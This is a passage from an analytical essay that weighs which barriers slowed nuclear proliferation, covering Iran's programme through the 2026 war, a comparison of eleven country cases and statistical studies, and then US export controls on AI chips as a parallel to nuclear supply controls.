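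The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The IAEA, which had to rely on satellite images, also reported extensive damage. Bombs had hit centrifuge workshops and the equipment at Isfahan for making uranium metal, which Iran would need for a weapon's core.

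Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years, while American defence intelligence had estimated only a few months in an early assessment that was leaked. These judgements all depend on what Iran still had outside the ruined plants, especially uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a satellite image, taken four days before the first attack, of a truck with 18 containers at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, and judged that Iran was probably moving highly enriched uranium there, possibly its whole stock.

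A small plant could be enough to enrich that uranium for a bomb, and Iran might already own the machines to equip one. The Institute for Science and International Security names a tunnel complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible place to rebuild. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily and would probably have noticed any attempt to enrich the stock further. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw them. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Rauf (2025) observes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the strikes badly damaged both the nuclear programme and the system for monitoring it. The strikes lengthened breakout time but made a breakout harder to detect.

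### The war of 2026

Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites under an arrangement reached that September. The UN restored its sanctions later that month, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the process. Iran then stopped carrying out the arrangement, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

In early 2026 Iran and the United States negotiated through Oman. On 27 February Oman's foreign minister said that Iran had agreed to convert its enriched uranium irreversibly into low-grade fuel and to readmit inspectors. The United States demanded that Iran go further by dismantling Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan and shipping the uranium abroad, according to Report's *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 28 February Israel and the United States attacked, and the first strikes killed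 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The heaviest fighting ended in April, and in June the United States and Iran reached a preliminary accord. They agreed to discuss what to do with the enriched uranium, which would at a minimum be diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision. The accord allowed 60 days to finish a permanent agreement, according to AzerNEWS's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026), but none followed. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). UN sanctions were already back in force, so the Council had few new penalties to threaten.

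In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, or whether Iran had diverted any to a weapon. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* gives the missing quantities as 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Together these equal the agency's estimate for June 2025 of the uranium Iran held as gas, so they are the last known figures and do not account for any enrichment since. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026) reports that the agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

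Some evidence suggests that Iran has not rebuilt. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he had seen no sign of attempts to repair the bombed facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But analysts can use satellites to check only the places they know about. Vice-President Vance claimed in mid-2026 that the attacks had destroyed Iran's ability to enrich uranium, as reported in the Iran Herald's *JD Vance dismisses Iran's peace talks denial*, but the inspectors' evidence does not show this.

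Lower-level fighting continued in November. Iran refused to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently, and it insisted on keeping its uranium in the country. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Saudi channel's report that the Trump administration would now accept enrichment in Iran up to 3.67 per cent. No official confirmed this, but it would restore the 2015 limit after two bombing campaigns. However, *US-not looking for-agreement with Iran* (Vestnik Kavkaza) quotes Trump as saying that he is not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form".

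### Did the barriers buy two decades?

The individual delays to Iran's nuclear programme add up to about nine years, even if we take the most generous figure for each. The suspension gained a little over two years, sabotage two, the 2015 agreement a little over three before Iran began to leave it, and the strikes of 2025 another two. Some of these delays may have overlapped. Supporters of controls and pressure can point out that Iran still has no known weapon in late 2026, more than two decades after its secret enrichment programme was exposed in 2002. To account for two decades, we would have to credit export controls with most of Iran's slow start before 2003, or find another reason for its restraint afterwards.

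Iran learned to enrich uranium despite the barriers, so critics say they failed. By 2025 it was making advanced centrifuges itself, and neither sanctions nor bombs could remove the knowledge. But delay can still be worthwhile if governments use the time to reach a settlement. They did so in 2015, and for about three years the agreement provided both a longer breakout time and close inspections. The American withdrawal gave up much of what earlier pressure had gained.

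The third reading, that Iran was hedging and had not decided to build a weapon, best fits the years just before the strikes. From early 2023 at the latest, Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about 12 days. It stayed that close for more than two years without making any weapon-grade uranium, and American intelligence found no decision to resume the weapons work. Production difficulty had nearly disappeared as a barrier by then, so it cannot explain why Iran stopped enriching at 60 per cent.

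Fear of attack probably explains some of Iran's restraint. Inspectors would probably have detected enrichment to 90 per cent within days, and Israel and the United States had both threatened to use force. Enrichment was also useful without a bomb, since Iran could trade limits on it for relief from sanctions. If this is right, the threat of force restrained Iran more effectively than the attacks since have, because Iran's leaders still had something to lose by building a weapon. In September 2026, new American assessments suggested that Iran's leaders believed they understood the limits of American pressure better than before, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

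The earlier barriers still matter when a government is hedging, because it needs centrifuges even if it wants only the option of a bomb. Controls delayed the point at which Iran had that option, but they did not necessarily delay a bomb, because Iran might not have built one as soon as it could.

### The religious ruling

Iranian officials instead give a religious reason for their restraint. In May 2025 the government repeated that Khamenei had issued a religious decree ruling out nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran is boosting its enriched uranium stockpile, UN watchdog says*. Von Hippel and Mousavian date the ruling to 2003 and acknowledge that its force is disputed.

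The timing weakens the claim that Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons alone restrained Iran. He had been supreme leader since 1989, so the weapons programme that stopped in 2003 had operated under him. It stopped soon after outsiders discovered Natanz and while American troops were occupying neighbouring Iraq. Those events are enough to explain the halt, whatever Khamenei believed. The ruling also did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which brought it close to a weapon without breaking the ban on having one.

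The ruling may still have made the halt more durable. Once the leader had publicly called the weapons forbidden, an official who wanted to restart the programme would have had to argue against him, much as NPT membership helps opponents of a bomb in other governments. The evidence fits this explanation no better than it fits a hedging strategy without sincere religious objections. Any restraint the ruling provided depended heavily on the authority of one man, whom the attackers killed on the first day of the war. A successor could issue a different ruling.

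### What other governments may conclude

Von Hippel and Mousavian argue that the attacks have given other states more reason to want nuclear weapons. On 7 April 2026 Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization", and they write that any country facing such a threat would want a deterrent of its own. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) warns that fear of attack and doubts about American guarantees may tempt more governments to seek the bomb. GZERO Media draws the usual contrast between Iraq, Libya and Ukraine, which were attacked after giving up weapons or weapons programmes, and North Korea, which built bombs and whose government survived.

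Perkovich thinks this comparison is too simple. Libya could not have made a bomb. North Korea had plutonium before anyone could stop it, and it could have responded to an attack by devastating Seoul with conventional weapons. He thinks adversaries of the United States or Israel should instead learn that a state seeking the bomb will face sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing before it has a usable deterrent.

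Both arguments can be true, because the first is about how much a state wants a weapon and the second its chances of getting one. A government without a secret, well-protected programme has good reason to heed Perkovich's warning. But the warning applies to hedging as well as to building a bomb, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran while American intelligence still judged that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. A government that concludes hedging is dangerous might give up enrichment, or it might hide the work and try to build a bomb quickly.

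The damage to negotiation and inspection is clearer. Iran largely kept to the 2015 agreement until a year after the United States broke it, and the attacks in 2025 and 2026 both came during talks. Both attacks also followed IAEA findings against Iran, and Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Von Hippel and Mousavian suspect that Iran keeps inspectors out partly because it fears their information could help its enemies choose targets. Other governments can raise the same objections if they are asked to limit their nuclear programmes in exchange for security, or to let inspectors in.

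Fear of an American attack matters much less for allies of the United States. Perkovich says they worry more about whether America would fight for them and whether it would lead efforts to punish them if they began to hedge. Von Hippel and Mousavian point out that Trump, after going to war over Iranian enrichment, has promised to support enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea and Saudi Arabia. He has also accepted Saudi Arabia's refusal to sign the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

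## Which barriers mattered most: the cases compared and the statistical studies

Iran faced so many barriers at once that its case alone cannot show which mattered most. The table below compares Iran with ten other countries whose leaders wanted nuclear weapons or seriously considered them.

| State | Did it want the weapon? | Could it make fissile material? | Could it buy what it lacked? | What stopped it? |
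|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | leaders divided | not yet, but within a few years | reactor fuel, for peaceful use only | opposition at home, competing military plans, American influence |
| Egypt | yes, until 1967 | no | no, the Soviet Union and China refused | production difficulty and refusals, then military defeat |
| India | leaders divided | yes, with foreign help | yes | nothing; tested in 1974 |
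| Pakistan | yes, urgently | not at first | centrifuge parts yes, a French reprocessing plant no | nothing; had a weapon by 1987 |
| South Korea | yes, under Park | no | nearly; it had a French contract | American pressure, with help from suppliers |
| Romania | it wanted the option | only in a laboratory | hot cells yes, an industrial plant no | suppliers, then the fall of Ceaușescu |
| Libya | yes, but without urgency | no | mostly | too few skilled people, weak institutions, then a deal |
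| Iraq | yes, but not above all else | not by 1991 | mostly | poor management, then war |
| Ukraine | some politicians did | no | it inherited warheads but could not replace them | need for aid, foreign pressure, the terms of the NPT |
| North Korea | yes | yes | centrifuge technology, later | nothing; tested in 2006 |
| Iran | it wanted at least the option | yes, in the 2020s | yes, secretly | probably fear of attack and hope of sanctions relief |

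India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons, and supply controls did not block any of them at the decisive step. India bought its reactor before the supplier countries had organised, Pakistan bought its centrifuges as separate parts, and North Korea made the plutonium for its first bomb in its own reactor.

No single barrier explains the other eight cases. Egypt and Libya never came close to making fissile material, while Sweden and Iran could have gone further than they did.

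These eleven cases include only countries whose nuclear efforts got far enough to leave a record, so they are not a representative sample. Historians also dispute several entries in the last column.

### Counting country-years

Political scientists have tried to get around this problem by comparing nearly all countries at once. They usually work with country-years, so Sweden in 1958 is one observation and Sweden in 1959 is another. For each one, they record facts such as income, rivalries and alliances, and judge whether the government was exploring a nuclear weapon, pursuing one or acquiring one. They can then estimate which conditions made a government more likely to reach the next stage.

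This method produces thousands of observations but few cases of a state building nuclear weapons. Only ten states have ever done so, and a study that ends in 2000 includes nine of them. The coding also requires judgement. In 1959 Sweden had an official programme of protection research that included work on weapon designs. One researcher could code this as exploration and another as pursuit.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built one of the first datasets to separate three stages on the way to a weapon. They used hazard models, which estimate a state's chance of reaching a stage in a given year if it has not already reached it, and multinomial logit, which estimates the odds that a state is at one stage rather than another. They found that proliferation was more likely in countries with more developed economies, more external threats, fewer links to the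 world economy and no security guarantee from a great power. Jo and Gartzke (2007), who distinguished a state's willingness to build the bomb from its opportunity to do so, also found that threats and industrial capacity mattered.

These results gave some support to nearly every explanation. Development was a proxy for the production barrier, guarantees for the alliance explanation, and threats for motive. But neither study examined whether help from abroad, which supply controls are supposed to prevent, made a difference.

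### Kroenig on foreign help

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 (5,901 country-years). He looked only at what he calls sensitive assistance, which excludes ordinary reactors and means helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

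Of the twelve countries that received such help, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had a bomb by 2000, compared with six of the other 144. That is 25 per cent of the recipients and about 4 per cent of the rest, without adjusting for other differences between the two groups.

To make that allowance, Kroenig used a Cox model, a type of hazard model. It starts with a baseline risk that a country without the bomb acquires one in a given year, and multiplies this risk by a factor for each of the country's characteristics:

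risk = baseline risk × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is a characteristic, such as having received assistance (1) or not (0), and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. The coefficient for assistance was 2.093, and e^2.093 is about 8.1, so a country that had received assistance had about eight times the risk of a similar country that had not. Kroenig reports this as an increase of 711 per cent. The table gives the factors implied by his coefficients, first for all the countries and then for the 18 that already had a programme to produce weapons.

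| Characteristic | All 156 countries | 18 countries with a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Industrial capacity | 31 | 26 |
| A long-running rivalry | 11 (weak evidence) | 4.6 (could be chance) |
| A nuclear-armed ally | 0.17 (weak evidence) | 0.44 (could be chance) |
| One point more democratic on a 20-point scale | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Kroenig counts a country as having industrial capacity if it makes steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. He concludes that we should explain the spread of nuclear weapons by which states can get them rather than which states want them.

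The factors are much less precise than they look. The first figure in the table has a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28, based on the standard error of the assistance coefficient. The underlying risk was also tiny, with nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years, or about one in 650. Multiplying that by eight still gives a chance of only slightly more than 1 per cent a year.

Suppliers also do not choose recipients at random. Recipients had industrial capacity in about three-quarters of their country-years and a long-running rivalry in about three-quarters, compared with about a quarter for other countries. To address this, Kroenig matched each recipient's observations to the most similar ones from countries that had received nothing, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent. But matching adjusts only for differences a researcher has measured, and he had no measure of how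 badly each government wanted the bomb.

That omission matters because Matthew Fuhrmann found, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear technology. If sensitive help follows the same pattern, some of the effect Kroenig attributes to it comes from the desire for weapons that led governments to seek help. His best answer is the second column, which includes only countries already pursuing weapons. There the factor for assistance falls by almost half, with a range of about 1 to 17. Foreign help therefore probably speeds up an existing programme, but these data don't show by how much.

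Some of Kroenig's codings are also open to question. His list of recipients includes Egypt, which got French reprocessing help from 1980, but in the text he uses Egypt as the main example of a country that suppliers turned away. The list leaves out India, although an American firm helped design India's first reprocessing plant. Adding India would strengthen his result, and he reports that dropping any one of China, Israel or Pakistan does not overturn it.

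His case histories are more useful than the estimates for judging supply controls. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was working. Such help can pass on tacit knowledge, which Libya got little of from Khan's network. Kroenig's finding is therefore compatible with Montgomery's conclusion that most nuclear transfers achieved little. Sustained help from experienced people is the most valuable thing suppliers can withhold, and it is much harder to smuggle than parts.

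Selling ordinary power reactors is less dangerous than many people assume. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme gives a state more technical ability to build a bomb, but argues that it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. For example, the United States could threaten to withhold the loan for South Korea's second American reactor.

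### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

Kroenig's results offer weak evidence that security guarantees may persuade governments not to start weapons programmes but have less influence on those that have started. Across all countries, having a nuclear-armed ally was associated with a risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about 83 per cent lower. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from none. The evidence is weak because even the first result is consistent with no effect at the usual 95 per cent standard.

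Miller makes a similar argument about sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that made its threat to punish nuclear programmes credible. He finds that sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting. A selection effect hides these successes. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb, eight drop the idea because they fear sanctions, and two go ahead and continue despite being sanctioned. Anyone who studied only those two would conclude that sanctions never work.

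Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, written when he had just finished his doctorate. Miller found that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he attributes the falling interest in nuclear weapons largely to American policy. His studies of Pakistan and Taiwan add an exception to the rule about existing programmes. The threat of sanctions can stop one if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. South Korea in 1975 also fits this description.

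The timing alone does not prove Miller right. The nuclear suppliers organised themselves in the same years, and, as Robichaud notes in Asterisk, membership of the NPT had grown from 46 to 91 countries by 1975. Any of these changes could have caused a fall after 1980. Sweden had also stopped a decade before the American laws. The link with dependence on the United States is better evidence because it compares countries within the same period. But dependent countries often also have an American guarantee and an open economy, so it is hard to tell whether they feared sanctions or felt safe.

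Once a programme exists, pressure can backfire. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) uses data from 1945 to 2012 to argue that lasting peacetime commitments are the best way to persuade a state to reverse its programme. Coercion sometimes works but often makes further proliferation more likely. Iran's decision to enrich to 60 per cent after the sabotage of Natanz is consistent with this. Threats and offers also depend on each other, since a government has no reason to give way if sanctions will stay regardless. Miller (2019) advised American officials to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and to put nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with the same country.

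### The treaty and the limits of the data

Researchers cannot easily use the same methods on the NPT, because countries that never wanted a bomb joined it gladly. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that an ideal test would assign countries to the treaty at random, which nobody can do.

Another problem, raised by the political scientist Kaplow, is that most statistical studies assume the causes of proliferation were the same throughout the nuclear age. Since 1945 the technology has become easier to get, the Cold War has ended, and a system of treaties and inspections has grown up. An average over the entire period may therefore describe no part of it accurately. Industrial capacity, for instance, could have been decisive in 1950 and much less important by 1990.

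In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables that earlier researchers considered significant, to check how robust the statistical literature as a whole is. He used three methods. Extreme bounds analysis repeats an estimate with many combinations of other variables to see whether the result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and uses it to predict the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data into groups, and can find complicated patterns that an ordinary regression would miss.

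Only a minority of the 31 variables explained past proliferation well, and even fewer helped to predict it. Bell concludes that the findings in this literature are more tentative than scholars usually realise. Prediction is difficult partly because countries so rarely acquire nuclear weapons. In a dataset like Kroenig's, someone who predicted every year that no country would get the bomb would be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time, so a sophisticated model has very little room to do better.

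The proposed causes may still be important despite Bell's test. In their reply to Bell, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) accept most of his criticisms but point out that a variable can perform badly because it measures the wrong thing. Solingen's theory is that leaders who want to integrate their countries into the world economy avoid the bomb. Researchers usually test this with the ratio of trade to national income. Using that ratio, Kroenig found that economic integration had no effect, while Singh and Way found that it did. Solingen and Malnight reply that the ratio does not measure a leader's strategy. For example, Park turned South Korea towards the world economy in 1964, when its trade was still very low.

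They have an obvious interest in defending Solingen's theory, but the general point is sound, and it applies to political systems too. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) note that many studies had found little or no link between a country's type of government and its pursuit of the bomb. A scale from autocracy to democracy cannot show whether personalist dictators differ from other autocrats, although the research Montgomery cites suggests that they do.

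Given Bell's findings, ranking the barriers by the size of their coefficients would be a mistake. An estimate such as Kroenig's is most convincing where case histories show the same process, as they do for French help to Israel. The norm cannot be ranked by coefficient at all, because the models have no good measure of it and treaty membership is a poor substitute.

### Why later programmes were slower

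Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that nuclear programmes became slower as technology spread, the opposite of what we would expect if technical difficulty were the main obstacle. He counts seventeen "dedicated" projects, which began with a clear commitment by a country's top leaders to build a bomb. According to The Diplomat's summary of his results, all seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about seventeen years.

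If early and late projects had been equally likely to succeed, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The result depends on Hymans's definition. Every early project counts as a success partly because he leaves out tentative explorations such as Sweden's, where leaders never committed to a bomb. He also counts a project as unsuccessful if its government shut it down for any reason, so the failures include projects that leaders gave up under pressure from an ally as well as projects whose engineers failed.

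Hymans does not think a lack of money explains the slowdown. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium, and the countries that failed were on average richer when they started than those that succeeded. He also does not think the NPT was the main cause, because the slowdown began while inspections and export bans were still weak.

Hymans blames management instead. The American, Soviet, British and French projects succeeded partly because scientists and engineers controlled their own work and leaders listened to them. Later projects were mostly in developing countries where a ruler could easily overrule his experts, and Hymans thinks that the more such a ruler wanted the bomb, the more likely he was to interfere.

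China fits Hymans's argument even though Mao's government had little respect for experts, because Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran the Chinese project, protected his scientists from politics. He told them, "As a manager, I am a servant." They tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after the project began and three years ahead of schedule. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many scientists to work on farms and disrupted China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans suspects that with a merely competent manager, China would not have had a bomb for at least another decade.

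Braut-Hegghammer gives a similar account of Iraq and Libya, but she thinks Iraq was near a breakthrough by 1991, while Hymans says it clearly was not. He adds that Saddam's regime treated the programme as expendable, keeping its top nuclear workers inside their facilities as human shields when the American bombing began. Hymans also traces Iraq's secret project to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which would be another case of coercion making proliferation more likely.

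Supply controls are the most obvious rival explanation for the slowdown, because suppliers began to organise only a few years after 1970. Kroenig's data count against controls as the full explanation. Ten of his twelve recipients first received sensitive nuclear help after 1970, so later programmes did not lack offers. But much of that help was incomplete. France never delivered Pakistan's reprocessing plant, and Libya's centrifuges arrived without their rotating parts. Controls probably slowed poorly run programmes further by forcing them to rely on middlemen and assemble equipment nobody had taught them to use.

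Hymans's theory is also hard to refute. He allows that badly governed states can succeed eventually, and he attributes China's success to an exceptional manager. By his account, North Korea would be a slow success and Libya a typical failure, but he could have explained the opposite outcomes almost as easily. His evidence for a slowdown is stronger than his evidence that management caused it.

### Fewer attempts or slower ones

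Scholars disagree about which of four barriers mattered most. Robichaud tentatively chooses the norm, while Gheorghe chooses the suppliers' regulation of the nuclear market. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer emphasise a state's ability to run a complicated project, and Miller emphasises American pressure. They disagree partly because Miller and Robichaud mainly ask why so few governments tried to build a bomb, while Hymans asks why those that tried so often failed.

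Hymans's count gives a rough idea of how much each question matters. Seventeen projects produced ten nuclear-armed states. If the other seven had succeeded, the total would have been seventeen, still near the bottom of Kennedy's range of 15 to 25. The remaining gap comes from countries that never made a serious attempt. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. The Diplomat points out that people quoting him often omit his condition that these countries would also need fissile material. Even if only half of them could have produced that material, abstention kept down the number of nuclear states at least as much as failure did.

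For countries that depended on the United States, the best-supported reason for forgoing nuclear weapons is the combination of a security guarantee and a threat of punishment. South Korea shows how this worked, Miller's correlation suggests that the pattern is general, and Singh and Way's result on guarantees is consistent with it. We cannot say how much of the effect came from protection and how much from fear of punishment, because the same ally usually offered the protection and made the threat.

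This explanation does not cover the many countries with no nuclear-armed protector. Most of them probably had little reason to want a bomb, and the norm may have helped keep it that way. Müller and Schmidt, as reported in The Diplomat, counted only ten states with nuclear weapons activities in 2005, fewer than 6 per cent of UN members and the smallest share since 1945. Hymans thinks governments increasingly regard a new nuclear programme as paranoid rather than prudent, and he notes that tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not set off the expected rush. This evidence is consistent with Robichaud's ranking, but also with a simple lack of motive. There is a good case that the norm made restraint last, but ranking it as the most important barrier is a judgement, since no case or dataset isolates its effect.

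Once a government had committed to building a bomb, its ability to organise the work mattered more than the price of the machines. The production barrier would therefore protect us least from a well-governed industrial country, such as South Korea, if it reversed its decision not to build one.

Supply controls rank lower. Kemp complains, according to Nextgov, that governments rely on them too much, and Pakistan's case supports his view. The controls were most effective at stopping large, visible purchases, such as reprocessing plants, and at exposing what a buyer was doing, as in South Korea. Gheorghe's numbers are too small to justify ranking supply controls higher.

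Delay helped mainly when something else changed before the programme finished. Park accepted a bargain, Ceaușescu fell, Saddam started a war he lost, and Gaddafi decided he wanted trade and recognition more than a nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan's programme also took long enough for such changes to happen, and its government changed hands in 1977, but the new leaders wanted the bomb too.

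## AI chips: controlling computing power like fissile material

AI policymakers have borrowed most directly from supply controls, even though these were among the weaker barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the specialised chips that provide the computing power to train and run AI models. Supporters hope that chips will be easier to control than centrifuges were, because almost nobody can make the best chips.

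*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for governing AI through computing power. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms because they are information, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. Governments can count chips, keep them from particular buyers, and find large groups of them by the electricity they draw. Few companies make them, so governments have few places to watch.

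Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, since both are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. They add that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. This matters for controls because a state needs more uranium for each new bomb but can use the same chips to train one model after another.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. American export controls, however, are aimed at China, which has a large chip industry of its own. Nuclear supply controls worked best against countries like Romania, which struggled to develop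 the equipment themselves, so China is a much harder target than terrorists or small pariah states.

### One to three firms at each step

Nvidia, an American company, had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chip designs in the early 2020s, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. It has no chip factories and relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which in 2020 had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. Samsung in South Korea had the rest. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The processors also need very fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. Other firms build the chips into servers, and cloud companies buy many of these and rent out access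 to them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The chip firms are also all in the United States or in four places friendly to it (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). A buyer they refuse has far fewer other suppliers to turn to than Pakistan had in the 1970s.

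The comparison is a little too favourable to chip controls. It sets ordinary industrial goods such as vacuum pumps against some of the most specialised products in the world. It is also based on how few governments need to agree, rather than how many sellers a smuggler can find. After a chip leaves the factory, it may pass through distributors, server makers, resellers and data-centre operators, and any of them can sell it to the wrong customer.

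Still, AI chips are far harder to make than centrifuges. According to Kemp, a small team can develop a centrifuge good enough for making a bomb. A basic chip is nearly useless for training an advanced model, and no country makes the best chips alone. Sastry and colleagues note that China might manage without ASML's best machines, though much less efficiently. But inefficiency may not stop a determined government, just as it did not stop Stalin from mining poor uranium ore.

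### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits and of the machines for making them. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the bureau changed the limits to cover those too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such rules depend on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice if it goes to a third country, and stop a barred company from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The rules provide no way to do any of this.

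National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced American chips, as data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that renting out computing time was not an export, because the provider sends no goods to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

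The closest nuclear parallel to renting computing power from a cloud company is paying a foreign plant to enrich uranium for a country's reactors. The plant's operator decides how far to enrich the uranium, so it knows whether the product could go into a bomb, while a cloud company generally does not look at what its customers compute.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all the world's countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). During those eighteen months, the United States did not replace the rule's plan for third countries.

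Policy on direct sales to China changed just as often. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and in July it decided to allow them again. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

The bureau wrote this into its rules in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied as they passed through the United States.

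### China limits its own purchases

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also restricting imports to push its technology companies towards Chinese chips. In August it let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

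By November about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China in its latest quarter, enough for about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

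None of the nuclear cases was like this. Pakistan, Libya and Iran all wanted more than their suppliers would openly sell them, whereas here the American government agreed to the sales and the Chinese government held back. The small number of H200 chips in China is therefore weak evidence about how well American controls worked in 2026, just as Norway's lack of a bomb is weak evidence about the nonproliferation norm.

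The licensing also looks weak. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* summarises a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found no sign of activity at its listed address, and its owners had ties to a private equity firm under American trade restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, other priorities weakened American enforcement, as they did with Pakistan in the 1980s.

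### Renting and smuggling

In mid-November 2026 the United States issued a rule to restrict the renting of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or another listed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.
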